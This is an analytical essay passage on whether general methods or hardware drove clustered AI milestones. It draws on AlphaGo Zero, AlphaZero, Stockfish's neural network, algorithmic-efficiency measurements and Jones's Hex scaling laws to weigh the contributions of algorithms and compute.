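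The results support him more clearly on design than on discarding human knowledge. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning procedure as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master had a rating of 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, so most of the improvement came while the program still started from human games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, but only after a longer run of 40 days with a larger network. Still, human data was not necessary. When Silver and colleagues trained the same network design on human games alone, it was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day.

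Yudkowsky's figure of three days leaves out how many machines were running. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so 4.9 million games require nearly a billion searches. At 0.4 seconds each, a single machine would have taken more than twelve years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have had about 1,500 searches running at any moment. If each search needed a four-TPU machine like the one used to play the match, training took about 6,000 TPUs. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this, since one of his explanations for why nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero is that other groups couldn't get TPUs.

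Hanson answered that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that far exceed human ability, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He accepted that design can matter a great deal within such a tool, but he argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he could change his mind if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

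On Go alone, Yudkowsky has the stronger case. The gain of more than 1,100 points between March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, and January 2017, when Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, equals about 13 years of progress at the average rate for Go programs, allowing for the difference in scales, so progress was certainly lumpy. But a jump in a single game cannot explain a cluster across many fields unless the method also works elsewhere.

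### AlphaZero and the timing objection

In December 2017 DeepMind reported the first test of this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same procedure and network design. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and changed only one setting between games, the amount of random variation in AlphaZero's choice of moves, which depended on how many legal moves the game usually offers.

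Success in chess was far from certain. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and in every direction, which suits networks designed for images, but in chess, pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Monte Carlo tree search had given weak results in chess, and programs that put a neural network into a conventional search could not compete with programs that used faster, handwritten formulas. AlphaZero combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. According to the AlphaZero paper, this worked because Monte Carlo tree search averages many of the network's estimates, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas a conventional search picks out extreme values, so one bad estimate can decide the move.

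AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under two. It took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. The full training runs lasted 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, all on the same hardware. Go therefore took less than four times as long as chess, although its state space is far larger. This shows that one method can surpass the leading programs in games of very different size with broadly similar amounts of compute, though the times do not measure the minimum each game requires, because DeepMind fixed the number of training steps in advance.

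A shared method answers the timing objection better than faster hardware growth does, because it can remove the intervals between milestones rather than only shorten them. It also explains why the results did not arrive in the order of their training compute. Once a general method exists, every task that affordable hardware can handle becomes possible at once, and the order of results depends on which problem someone tackles first.

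AlphaZero's victories are weaker evidence about the cluster than they seem, because computers had beaten the world chess champion twenty years earlier and had recently beaten human shogi champions. AlphaZero's method cannot explain wins that came before it, and it does not explain every later success either. It needs exact rules, so that it can simulate the consequences of a move, and both players must be able to see everything. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used a different family of methods, without deep neural networks.

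### The hardware behind AlphaZero's win over Stockfish

AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to adjust the network. On a single four-TPU machine, generating the chess games would have taken about 15 months, and the Go games nearly five years. The "four hours" figure makes the method look impressive partly because so many chips were working in parallel. AlphaZero can also serve as an example for Sutton's hardware argument, since it combines search with learning, the two techniques he favours.

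Hardware may also explain AlphaZero's win over Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64% and a lead of 100 Elo points. It ran on four TPUs, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called gjm estimated the effect of that difference. Four TPUs at 180 trillion operations per second each, against 64 threads at about two billion instructions per second each, gave AlphaZero roughly 5,000 times the processing power, or about 12 doublings. If each doubling added 20 Elo points, which was a guess, the same power would have given Stockfish another 240 points, more than twice AlphaZero's lead. Even eight points per doubling would have been enough to close the gap. The reader concluded that chess programs might still play best without a neural network.

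This estimate wrongly treats a TPU operation as equivalent to an ordinary processor instruction. TPUs multiply large grids of numbers, while Stockfish's search consists mostly of decisions and look-ups, which run poorly on such chips, so DeepMind's four TPUs would not have helped Stockfish. Finding a way to play chess with that kind of hardware was part of the AlphaZero designers' achievement. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the result would have depended on the hardware and time available.

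Stockfish's later history allows a fairer test. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network as an alternative to the handwritten scoring formula and kept the conventional search. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, and the network runs well on ordinary processors. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points against the old formula over 60,000 fast games, and 89 over 40,000 longer ones. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network won even though it roughly halved the search speed.

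The reader was therefore wrong that the best size was zero. In the first of those tests, the network had no hardware advantage and scored 63%, almost the same as AlphaZero's 64%. But it still seems reasonable to suspect that hardware inflated AlphaZero's lead. Stockfish's developers noted that Stockfish 11, the last release without a neural network, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost the match. That gain came from just over three years of conventional improvement and was larger than AlphaZero's margin.

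The network then kept improving. According to the Stockfish project, by 2021 the program was at least 400 points stronger than its 2016 version, a gain of about 80 points a year. Lichess, a chess website, reports, citing the program's documentation, that the handwritten formula was about 250 points weaker than the network when the developers deleted it in August 2023. These gains came from software and are much larger than the 15 points a year assumed in the earlier worked example. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers, whereas Deep Blue needed a special-purpose machine.

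Tests on equal hardware don't count the computing used to train the network, and much of the calculation had moved from the match to training. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, part of the improvement in 2021 came from billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's approach. Volunteers had spent years of computing on Leela's games.

### How much better methods saved in image recognition

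Image recognition allows a more direct measurement. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Moore's law, with computing power per dollar doubling every two years, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

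The two savings multiply, so matching AlexNet in 2019 should have cost about 1/480 as much as in 2012. The 44-fold saving from new methods equals nine years of hardware progress at the old 20-month doubling. A team with the methods of 2019 and the same training photographs might have matched AlexNet on the hardware of about 2003.

The 44-fold figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet was almost fully trained after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother training schedule for the newer networks often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The last step, from 25-fold to 44-fold, came from a network that its designers found largely by automated search. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, notes that the count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used for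 that search. This improvement in method therefore depended partly on hardware.

A larger objection is that cheaper chips are only part of the growth in compute. Methods improved faster than chips, but companies' spending grew faster than either. Hernandez and Brown use OpenAI's estimate that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while methods became 25 times more efficient. Measured in orders of magnitude, better methods supplied about a fifth of the combined gain. If compute doubled every six months, as Epoch AI's slower estimate has it, the methods' share rises to a little over a quarter.

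Hernandez and Brown think their figure understates the contribution of methods, because it starts from a system that already works. They suggest that a scaled-up version of the Atari program might have needed 1,000 times more compute, or even more, to match AlphaGo. Nobody has tried, so the number is a guess, but it concerns the kind of improvement that matters most for clustering. A saving that doubles every 16 months is as smooth as Moore's law, so the timing objection applies to it too. It brings milestones closer together, but only a sudden improvement shared by many tasks can make them coincide.

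### Was backpropagation waiting for machines?

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, traces the error in the output back through the layers to work out how to adjust each connection. It became widely known in 1986. If it is the general method behind the surge, then *M* is 1986, and the hardware came later.

Earlier attempts give this reply some support. NeuroChess, a 1995 program that used a neural network to judge positions, won only 13% of its games against the conventional program GNU Chess. NeuroGo learned Go by self-play but never got beyond weak amateur level. Plaat remembers "many Master's theses of stubborn students" confirming that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, until GPUs made the Atari program possible in 2013. In 2015 Matthew Lai's program Giraffe played chess at international master level. Two years later Lai was one of the developers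 of AlphaZero, which had 5,000 TPUs for training.

But the design of networks changed between 1986 and 2017, as well as the speed of the chips. Hernandez and Brown attribute much of the saving in compute for image recognition to residual connections and to batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Batch normalisation alone cut the compute needed to reach one standard of accuracy 14-fold. When they tried to train one of the efficient networks without it, the network failed to learn at all. AlphaGo Zero used both techniques, and DeepMind took its network design directly from image recognition. Within two years of its invention, that design added 600 Elo points in Go, which is the best direct evidence that shared methods linked successes in different fields.

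However, both techniques date from 2015, so they cannot have started a surge that began in speech and images in 2011 and 2012. Monte Carlo tree search came earlier, but it did not improve results on photographs or speech. Backpropagation applies to all these fields, but it was already 25 years old when the surge began. The case for new methods is therefore strong for Go and for the pace of progress after 2015, but much weaker for the start of the surge.

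The ideal experiment would give researchers from before the surge a modern computer and see how far they got. Hernandez and Brown considered a similar question, what an elite team in 2012 could have done with far more compute, but dropped it because nobody can observe the answer. As a substitute, they considered recruiting able physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning and keeping recent results from them, but judged that this would cost too much.

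## The view that methods and machines cannot be credited separately

Chess allows something close to the experiment that Hernandez and Brown could not run, in which researchers from an earlier period get a modern computer. Old chess programs still work, and anyone can limit a new one to the amount of calculation per move that a 1990s computer could do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it convincingly.

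Christiano divides progress in chess among better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to credit to either software or hardware alone, because the improvement is in the program but would help little without the bigger computer.

Suppose that one method needs *n*² operations to handle a problem of size *n*, and another needs 1,000 × *n*. On a problem of size 100, the first takes 10,000 operations and the second takes 100,000, so the first is ten times faster. On a problem of size one million, the second is 1,000 times faster. A programmer who switches to the second method as computers become more powerful has improved the software, but how much the switch helps depends on how large a problem the hardware can handle.

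The gains from better methods and better hardware multiply, but the credit can still be divided by counting orders of magnitude, as in the previous section's estimates for image recognition. There is no single way to divide it when better methods save a larger share of the computation on larger machines, because the answer then depends on which machine is used to measure the saving.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Patel two more reasons in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* for doubting that credit can be divided cleanly between methods and machines. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. A larger model can also get more out of each chip, which looks like better software, but building that model requires paying for a great many chips.

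Shulman goes further than Christiano, arguing that hardware drove more of the progress than software, especially if hardware gets credit for the software discoveries that depended on it. Part of his case is that compute grew by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers grew by only a few. One reply is that a constant number of researchers can produce a steady stream of discoveries, so slow growth in their number doesn't show that methods contributed little.

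### Deep Blue's chips

Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, shows that hardware and method can be hard to separate. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Hsu (1999) estimates in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chip did for a single position.

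On an ordinary computer, each feature a programmer adds to the scoring formula slows down the search. Deep Blue's chips had circuits for all the features in its formula, so using more of them took no extra time. Hsu also built in procedures that would be inefficient in software. For instance, to generate one move, an 8 × 8 grid of circuits worked out all the possible moves at once and then picked one.

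During testing, a fault slowed a single chip to about 7 to 14% of its normal speed, so it examined about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. It still won all ten of its games against two of the top commercial programs. Search speed cannot explain that result, so the chip must have evaluated positions better. But it could run such an elaborate evaluation at that speed only because Hsu had built it into the circuits. The ten wins are therefore evidence for better methods if hardware is measured in positions per second, but for better hardware if it is measured in operations per second.

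The two matches against Kasparov are also hard to interpret. In 1996 an earlier version with 216 chips was level with two games left but lost 4–2. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. The team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but it spent most of its time on the scoring formula. Campbell and colleagues decline to credit the 1997 victory to any one factor.

### Swapping programs and computers

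A LessWrong forum contributor, hippke, had already run half of Christiano's test in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). The test matched Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program without a neural network, against slower versions of itself and older programs in 10,000 simulated matches. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine. From these matches, hippke found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, on a 100 MHz 486, a personal-computer processor from 1994, whereas IBM still needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

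In 2021, hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the work, this time using measurements of how fast Stockfish itself runs on old processors. It estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the chess programs actually sold for home computers reached it in about 2006.

The table in hippke's post suggests a date earlier than 1997, although hippke considers the 1997 date more accurate. There, Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions a move to reach 2850. At 22.5 seconds a move, the time hippke used to set the baseline, that is fewer than 4,000 positions a second, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search 6,200. A date as late as 1997 makes sense only if the program gets about one second a move.

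Whichever date is used, better methods greatly reduced the number of positions a program had to examine. In three minutes, Deep Blue examined more than 20 billion positions, over 250,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 seems to need per move for a similar rating. The comparison is rough, because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs and Kasparov's from games against people.

For the other half of the test, hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server, with equal hardware and thinking time. Of 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 940 Elo points behind. Its rating on the new machine was about 2690, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994, a gain of 274 points from about 200 times as much compute.

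Those 274 points come to about 120 for each factor of ten in compute, half of the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found by fitting a line to the history of chess programs. The difference could arise because better programs produced some of the apparent effect of hardware in that history, or because Rebel, written for slow computers, made poor use of a fast one. The match result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Christiano's view implies that they are largely the same.

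Of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the old Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the new server, hippke credits 23% to compute and 77% to algorithms. The split was more even over a shorter period. Over eight years, good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the 2013 version, Stockfish 3, that much extra compute closed 30 to 50% of its gap to Stockfish 13, depending on the rating list used to measure the gap.

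Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. When hippke instead slowed the newer version to match the older one, the factor was about 27, though this was based on only ten games. These factors are close enough to give a meaningful estimate of the compute that better methods saved over eight years. Over a quarter of a century, the saving varies too much with the strength of play for such an estimate to make sense.

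### The answer depends on how strong the program has to be

Even for one version of one chess program, the rating gained from doubling compute depends on how much compute the program already has. When hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish 8 examined per move from 17.5 million, its rating fell by 14 points. Halving the number from 8,500 lowered the rating by 335 points.

Christiano used hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Fritz's developers could have won while spending about 50 times less on computing if they had used Stockfish 8's methods, or well over 1,000 times less if they had run their own program on modern hardware. So if the aim is to play at the 1995 level cheaply, hardware has contributed more than methods.

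The result is reversed if the aim is to play at the level of 2015. Christiano thinks the old programs basically cannot be scaled up that far. Rebel, for example, was about 940 points short of Stockfish 13 on equal hardware. At 120 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it would need nearly eight such increases to catch up. That estimate is probably too low, because the gains from extra compute shrink as a program gets stronger.

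| Strength to be matched | How many times less compute the newer program needs |
|---|---|
| Fritz in 1995 | about 50 |
| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | about 800 |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | about 70 million, by extrapolation |

These comparisons use different pairs of programs, so the table exaggerates how smoothly the saving grows. Stockfish 13 also has a neural network and Stockfish 8 doesn't, which could explain some of the difference between 50 and 800. The difference between 50 and 70 million is much harder to explain this way. Better methods saved the most computation at playing strengths that nobody could have reached with 1995 hardware.

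This may also be why chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line as computing power grew exponentially, even though each program's own gains level off. Programmers replaced each program with one that could use faster computers before the old one stopped benefiting from them. The data fit both the view that hardware produced the gains, since each new program mainly allowed the old relationship with compute to continue, and the view that methods did, since the line would have flattened without them.

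### Modern programs contain knowledge that took large computers to find

Running Stockfish on an old computer shows what that computer could have done with the right program, but not that anyone could have written the program at the time. Christiano warned about this when he proposed the test, because modern programs use stored endgames, opening moves and rules of thumb that came from playing or analysing huge numbers of games.

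He preferred Stockfish 8 to later versions because it had no neural network trained on a large machine. That reduces the problem but does not remove it. Developers of modern chess programs test changes to the code by playing thousands of fast games, so even a handwritten formula contains the results of a great deal of computing. By hippke's estimate, the largest collection of stored endgames adds only about 50 points, and opening books add little.

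Christiano's comparison may also err in the other direction, by understating what better methods can do at the 1995 level. As far as hippke knows, nobody tries to make modern programs play well on very slow computers, and a team that did might save far more than 50-fold in compute at that level. Programs with neural networks lose even more on old machines. Leela Chess Zero could reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute for the same rating.

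A reader of Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, a Go program. Running on a single processor core and barely looking ahead, KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur, which older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters of computers. If we consider only the hardware it plays on, better methods get the credit. But its strength comes from a network trained by self-play at great expense, so the reader gave most of the credit to the hardware that made such training practical.

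Another reader doubted that the chess results generalise to AI as a whole. Chess programs improved through a long series of small, specialised tricks, whereas in some other problems a single paper has cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude. This seems a fair objection to applying the chess figures elsewhere, but it matters less for the argument that credit cannot be divided, which requires only that the value of a method depends on the size of the machine in some important cases.

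### Why methods and hardware seem to improve at similar rates

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is the best-known attempt to compare the contributions of algorithms and hardware across several fields. It covers game playing, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true). In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware, so hardware accounted for between a half and two thirds of the combined gain.

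Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In both games, Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress. The general method was to estimate how much a program improves on faster computers, subtract that from the total improvement, and credit the rest to software. Any gain that depended on both hardware and software is therefore counted under one or the other, depending on which program and which computer speeds were used for the estimate.

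Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy. One older study found that each extra level of look-ahead, which required about six times the speed, was associated with a gain of 200 rating points between 1978 and 1989. If faster hardware caused all of that gain, software made no progress in those eleven years, which Grace finds implausible. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system, and the average program gained only 120 points.

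Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky, read a draft of these findings and asked why the two rates should be so similar. Huge companies make computer chips in a highly coordinated way, while small groups and individuals write most algorithms and copy from one another. There is no obvious reason for such different kinds of work to progress at about the same speed.

Hanson's preferred answer was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later suggested that programmers may also already know better methods and be waiting for machines large enough to make them worthwhile, as in the *n*² example above. In both cases, hardware progress determines how fast methods improve.

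This leads to a testable prediction. By the time Hanson wrote, processors were no longer getting much faster at running steps in sequence, but they were still getting better at running many steps in parallel. If he was right, methods that can use parallel hardware should have kept improving, while methods that must run their steps in order should have improved more slowly. The later success of neural networks fits the first half of the prediction but is not evidence about the second half, which is the better test.

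The similarity that Hanson wanted to explain is also fairly loose. He quoted a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 (3 orders of magnitude) and better algorithms for about 43,000 (4.6 orders). Grace warns that people tend to report such cases because progress was fast. In competitions for satisfiability programs, where the organisers collect results every year or two, performance improved by only 5 to 15% a year, compared with about 50% a year for computing power that doubles every 20 months.

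### A 1989 network with later methods

The chess tests vary the program and the computer. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did something similar for neural networks. He rebuilt one that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes, one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable connection strengths and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

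LeCun's network had misread 5% of the 2,007 test images. Karpathy's copy misread 82 of them, or 4.1%. The difference isn't surprising, because the original images seem to be lost and he had to substitute similar ones. He then kept the size of the network and the set of images fixed and added methods that researchers had adopted since 1989:

- A different way of scoring the network's answers during training raised the number of errors slightly, to 87, although the network now got every training image right.
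- A newer procedure for adjusting the connection strengths brought the errors down to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, brought them down to 43.
- Randomly switching off some units during training, together with a simpler type of unit, brought them down to 32.

Later methods thus removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or new images, which is good evidence that methods matter even on a tiny scale. But Karpathy did not hold compute fixed. The last version went through the images 80 times instead of 23, so training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. Some of the new methods worked by making extra training useful, whereas running the original version for longer had not helped much.

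More data helped too. With about seven times as many images, the old methods made 54 errors and the new ones 24. Better methods cut errors by a factor of 2.6 with the small set of images and 2.3 with the large one. In this case the gains from methods and data roughly multiplied, so crediting a fixed factor to each would be approximately right.

The techniques that failed to help also show this adaptation. After these changes, Karpathy tried several other modern techniques on the small network and got no significant improvement. A miniature transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than the 1989 type of network. He notes that residual connections and batch normalisation, which greatly reduced the computing needed for later image recognition, become relevant only in much larger networks. A researcher who learned of them in 1989 would have had little reason to use them.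 Karpathy thought further progress on the 1989 problem would have required a bigger computer.

### Trial and error as a hardware requirement

Karpathy's rerun also shows that faster hardware speeds up the search for methods. Training the five versions that led to the final result once each took minutes on his laptop. It would have taken about four weeks on the 1989 workstation, not counting the ideas that failed.

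This view changes the formula in the previous section, which treats the year when the hardware becomes affordable, *H*, and the year when someone finds the method, *M*, as independent. If finding a method takes a lot of computing, *M* also depends on hardware. Suppose that researchers have to make 100 training runs as large as the final one before they find a method that works. With compute doubling every 20 months, they will have enough for the whole search about 11 years after they first have enough for a single run. Growth in computing power would then have determined when the method was found, even though in hindsight the hardware would seem to have been ready for a decade, with only the method missing.

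Fields that use the same chips would also become able to do this kind of experimenting at about the same time, which is another way hardware could make results arrive together. But this explanation can be made to fit almost any date, because nobody has a good count of the failed runs behind most discoveries and one can assume more or fewer of them. It also doesn't apply to every important method, since backpropagation came long before the hardware that made it useful.

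## How much more computing a larger game requires

The timing objection assumes that a program needs vastly more computing power to win at a vastly larger game. In the simplest version, the computation needed is proportional to the number of positions. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, by the lower of the usual estimates, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so Go would need 10¹²⁶ times as much computation. With hardware doubling in power every 20 months, programs would have won at Go about 700 years after they won at chess, instead of 19.

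That may be roughly right for solving a game. But a program that only has to win looks some moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches, and the amount of computing this takes depends differently on the size of the game.

### Looking a few moves ahead

If each position offers *b* legal moves, looking *d* moves ahead leads to *b*ᵈ positions, counting each player's turn as one move. For a given depth, this number depends on the branching factor *b*, which is about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, not on the total number of positions in the game.

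Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s, avoids much of this work without changing the move the program chooses. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it level with its opponent. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it a queen behind. It can drop B immediately, because that reply makes B worse than A, whatever the other replies are.

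The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the ideal case it always tries the best move first. It still has to consider all of its own alternatives, but it needs only one good reply to reject each of them. Half of the levels in the search then multiply the work by *b* and the other half multiply it by one, so the total is about

*b*^(*d*/2)

instead of *b*ᵈ. A program that can examine *N* positions can therefore look about 2 log *N* / log *b* moves ahead. For a million positions, that is 12/1.544 = 7.8 moves in chess and 12/2.398 = 5.0 in Go.

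| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 35 | 250 |
| Moves ahead with a million positions | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Extra moves ahead from a thousandfold speed-up | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Extra computation for each further move | 5.9-fold | 15.8-fold |
| Years of hardware growth for each further move, doubling every 20 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The same growth in hardware therefore brings faster progress in chess than in Go. The chess figure of 5.9 is realistic, since the older study that Grace cites found that each extra level of look-ahead required a computer about six times as fast.

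To look 7.8 moves ahead in Go, a program would have to examine about two billion positions, roughly 2,000 times as many as in chess. Hardware that doubles every 20 months takes 18 years to improve that much, which is close to the actual gap of 19 years only by coincidence. If we start instead from the 20 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes, Go needs about 500,000 times as many, and the predicted gap is more than 31 years. Looking equally far ahead also isn't equally useful in the two games, because a game of Go lasts about three times as long. But both estimates are far below 700 years, solely because they count the positions that a program searches instead of all the positions that exist.

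Practical chess programs come close to the ideal move order and also use risky shortcuts to reduce the search further. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Stockfish uses a shallow search to decide the order of moves for a deeper one. It can stop searching a line that still looks good after giving the opponent a free turn, assuming that a real move would be better still. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply. Many of these shortcuts depend on knowledge of chess.

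### Judging positions the program has never seen

A program that has learned to judge positions can play well with much less searching. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue, although Go is a larger game than chess.

A network can learn to play a game well from a tiny share of its positions, as AlphaZero's training shows. In each of its three games, the network learned from 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions. That is about one in 10³⁴ of the positions in chess and one in 10¹⁶⁰ of those in Go. A program that had only memorised its examples would have reached unfamiliar positions soon after the opening. AlphaZero played well because many positions have features in common, so what the network learned from some also applied to others.

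This similarity is particularly clear in Hex. Players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. A player's prospects depend on which groups of cells they can still connect. *From Images to Connections* (2023) gives an example of two positions that look very different, on boards of different sizes, but are identical when redrawn as networks of possible connections. On a large board, much of the visible detail doesn't affect who is winning. Some neural networks trained on one board size can also apply what they have learned to another.

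It still takes more computing to evaluate each position on a bigger board. During training, AlphaZero took 200 milliseconds to choose a move in Go and 40 in chess, with the same number of rounds of search. That fivefold difference is close to the ratio of 361 points on a Go board to 64 squares on a chessboard. The computing needed per position seems to grow with the number of places on the board, which is tiny compared with the number of ways to fill them.

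AlphaZero's first published training times showed a smaller gap between chess and Go than its final results did. In the final results, DeepMind (2018) reported 13 days of training for Go, about 35 times as long as the 9 hours for chess. AlphaZero took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, compared with four hours to overtake Stockfish, but this comparison understates the gap. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, while that AlphaGo had only recently passed the best players, so AlphaZero must have reached champion level in chess in less than four hours. Still, a factor of 35 is only one and a half orders of magnitude, while Go has 126 orders of magnitude more positions than chess.

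### One game on seven sizes of board

Chess and Go differ in much more than size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) isolated the effect of size by applying one learning method to one game, Hex, on boards of different sizes. The rules of Hex work on a board of any size and are simple enough to run very quickly on a graphics card. The game is still hard to play well, since programs overtook people on large boards only in 2020.

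Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with neural networks ranging from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models at different stages of training and rated the snapshots from about 700 million games against one another. To fix the top of the rating scale, Jones also had the best models play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they matched it. The project took roughly 600 hours on graphics cards.

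For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any model had reached. On every board, this rating stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. The straight part of the lines is approximately

rating = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430 *n* − 4,400

where *C* is training compute in operations, *n* is the number of cells along one side of the board, and zero is perfect play. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 Elo points. Making the board one cell longer on each side takes away 430 points, and it takes 10^(430/510), or seven times, as much compute to win them back.

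There are six such steps from 3×3 to 9×9, so perfect play on the largest board needs 7⁶, or about 118,000, times as much compute as on the smallest, an increase of five orders of magnitude. The number of ways to fill the board, with each cell empty or holding either player's stone, rises from 3⁹ to 3⁸¹, or by 34 orders of magnitude. Excluding impossible positions would hardly change that increase. Doubling every 20 months, compute would take 28 years to grow by five orders of magnitude and 190 years to grow by 34.

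The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the area of the board, while the compute needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the length of its side. Going from 3×3 to 4×4 multiplies the number of arrangements by about 2,200, and going from 8×8 to 9×9 multiplies it by 129 million, but the compute rises sevenfold each time. Jones found that a network with only 500,000 adjustable connection strengths could play perfectly on the 9×9 board, which has more than 10³⁸ arrangements.

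The factor of seven is somewhat uncertain. To check whether the ratings depended on which models played each other, Jones played every model against a single strong opponent. The general pattern was the same, but the data were noisier, and the slopes imply a factor of almost ten per step, or nearly six orders of magnitude from 3×3 to 9×9. By either estimate, larger boards need more compute, but the increase is a small fraction of what one would expect from the number of positions.

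Performance improved smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some level of compute, as if the network had hit on a key insight, or whether such insights might be available only above some board size, but neither happened. The results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones included more sizes. Smooth improvement can still produce sudden news, because a program starts beating champions as soon as its rating passes theirs.

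### Exchanging training for thinking time

All of these ratings came from programs that did the same amount of searching before each move. Jones also varied the search on the 9×9 board, from a single position to 512, and found that training and searching could substitute for each other. A program trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute at run time, and this trade-off continued until the program was hardly searching at all.

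This surprised Jones, who had expected adding compute at run time to be a much more efficient way to gain strength than adding it in training. Jones suggests as an explanation that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Replacing computing during play with extra training is very useful to a team trying to beat a champion, because the program has only a few minutes for each move in a match but can be trained for weeks on thousands of chips. At the rate Jones measured, a team whose match computer was 1,000 times too slow could make up for it with about 350 times as much training. Deep Blue did nearly all its computing during play, whereas AlphaZero did most of its computing in training. Programmers can therefore move on to a larger game with the same match hardware, or even less.

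Search remains valuable after training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that increasing a chess program's search from 200 to 1,600 positions per move raised its score against the same opponent from 32% to 75%, a gain of about 320 Elo points. The program used the same trained network in both cases.

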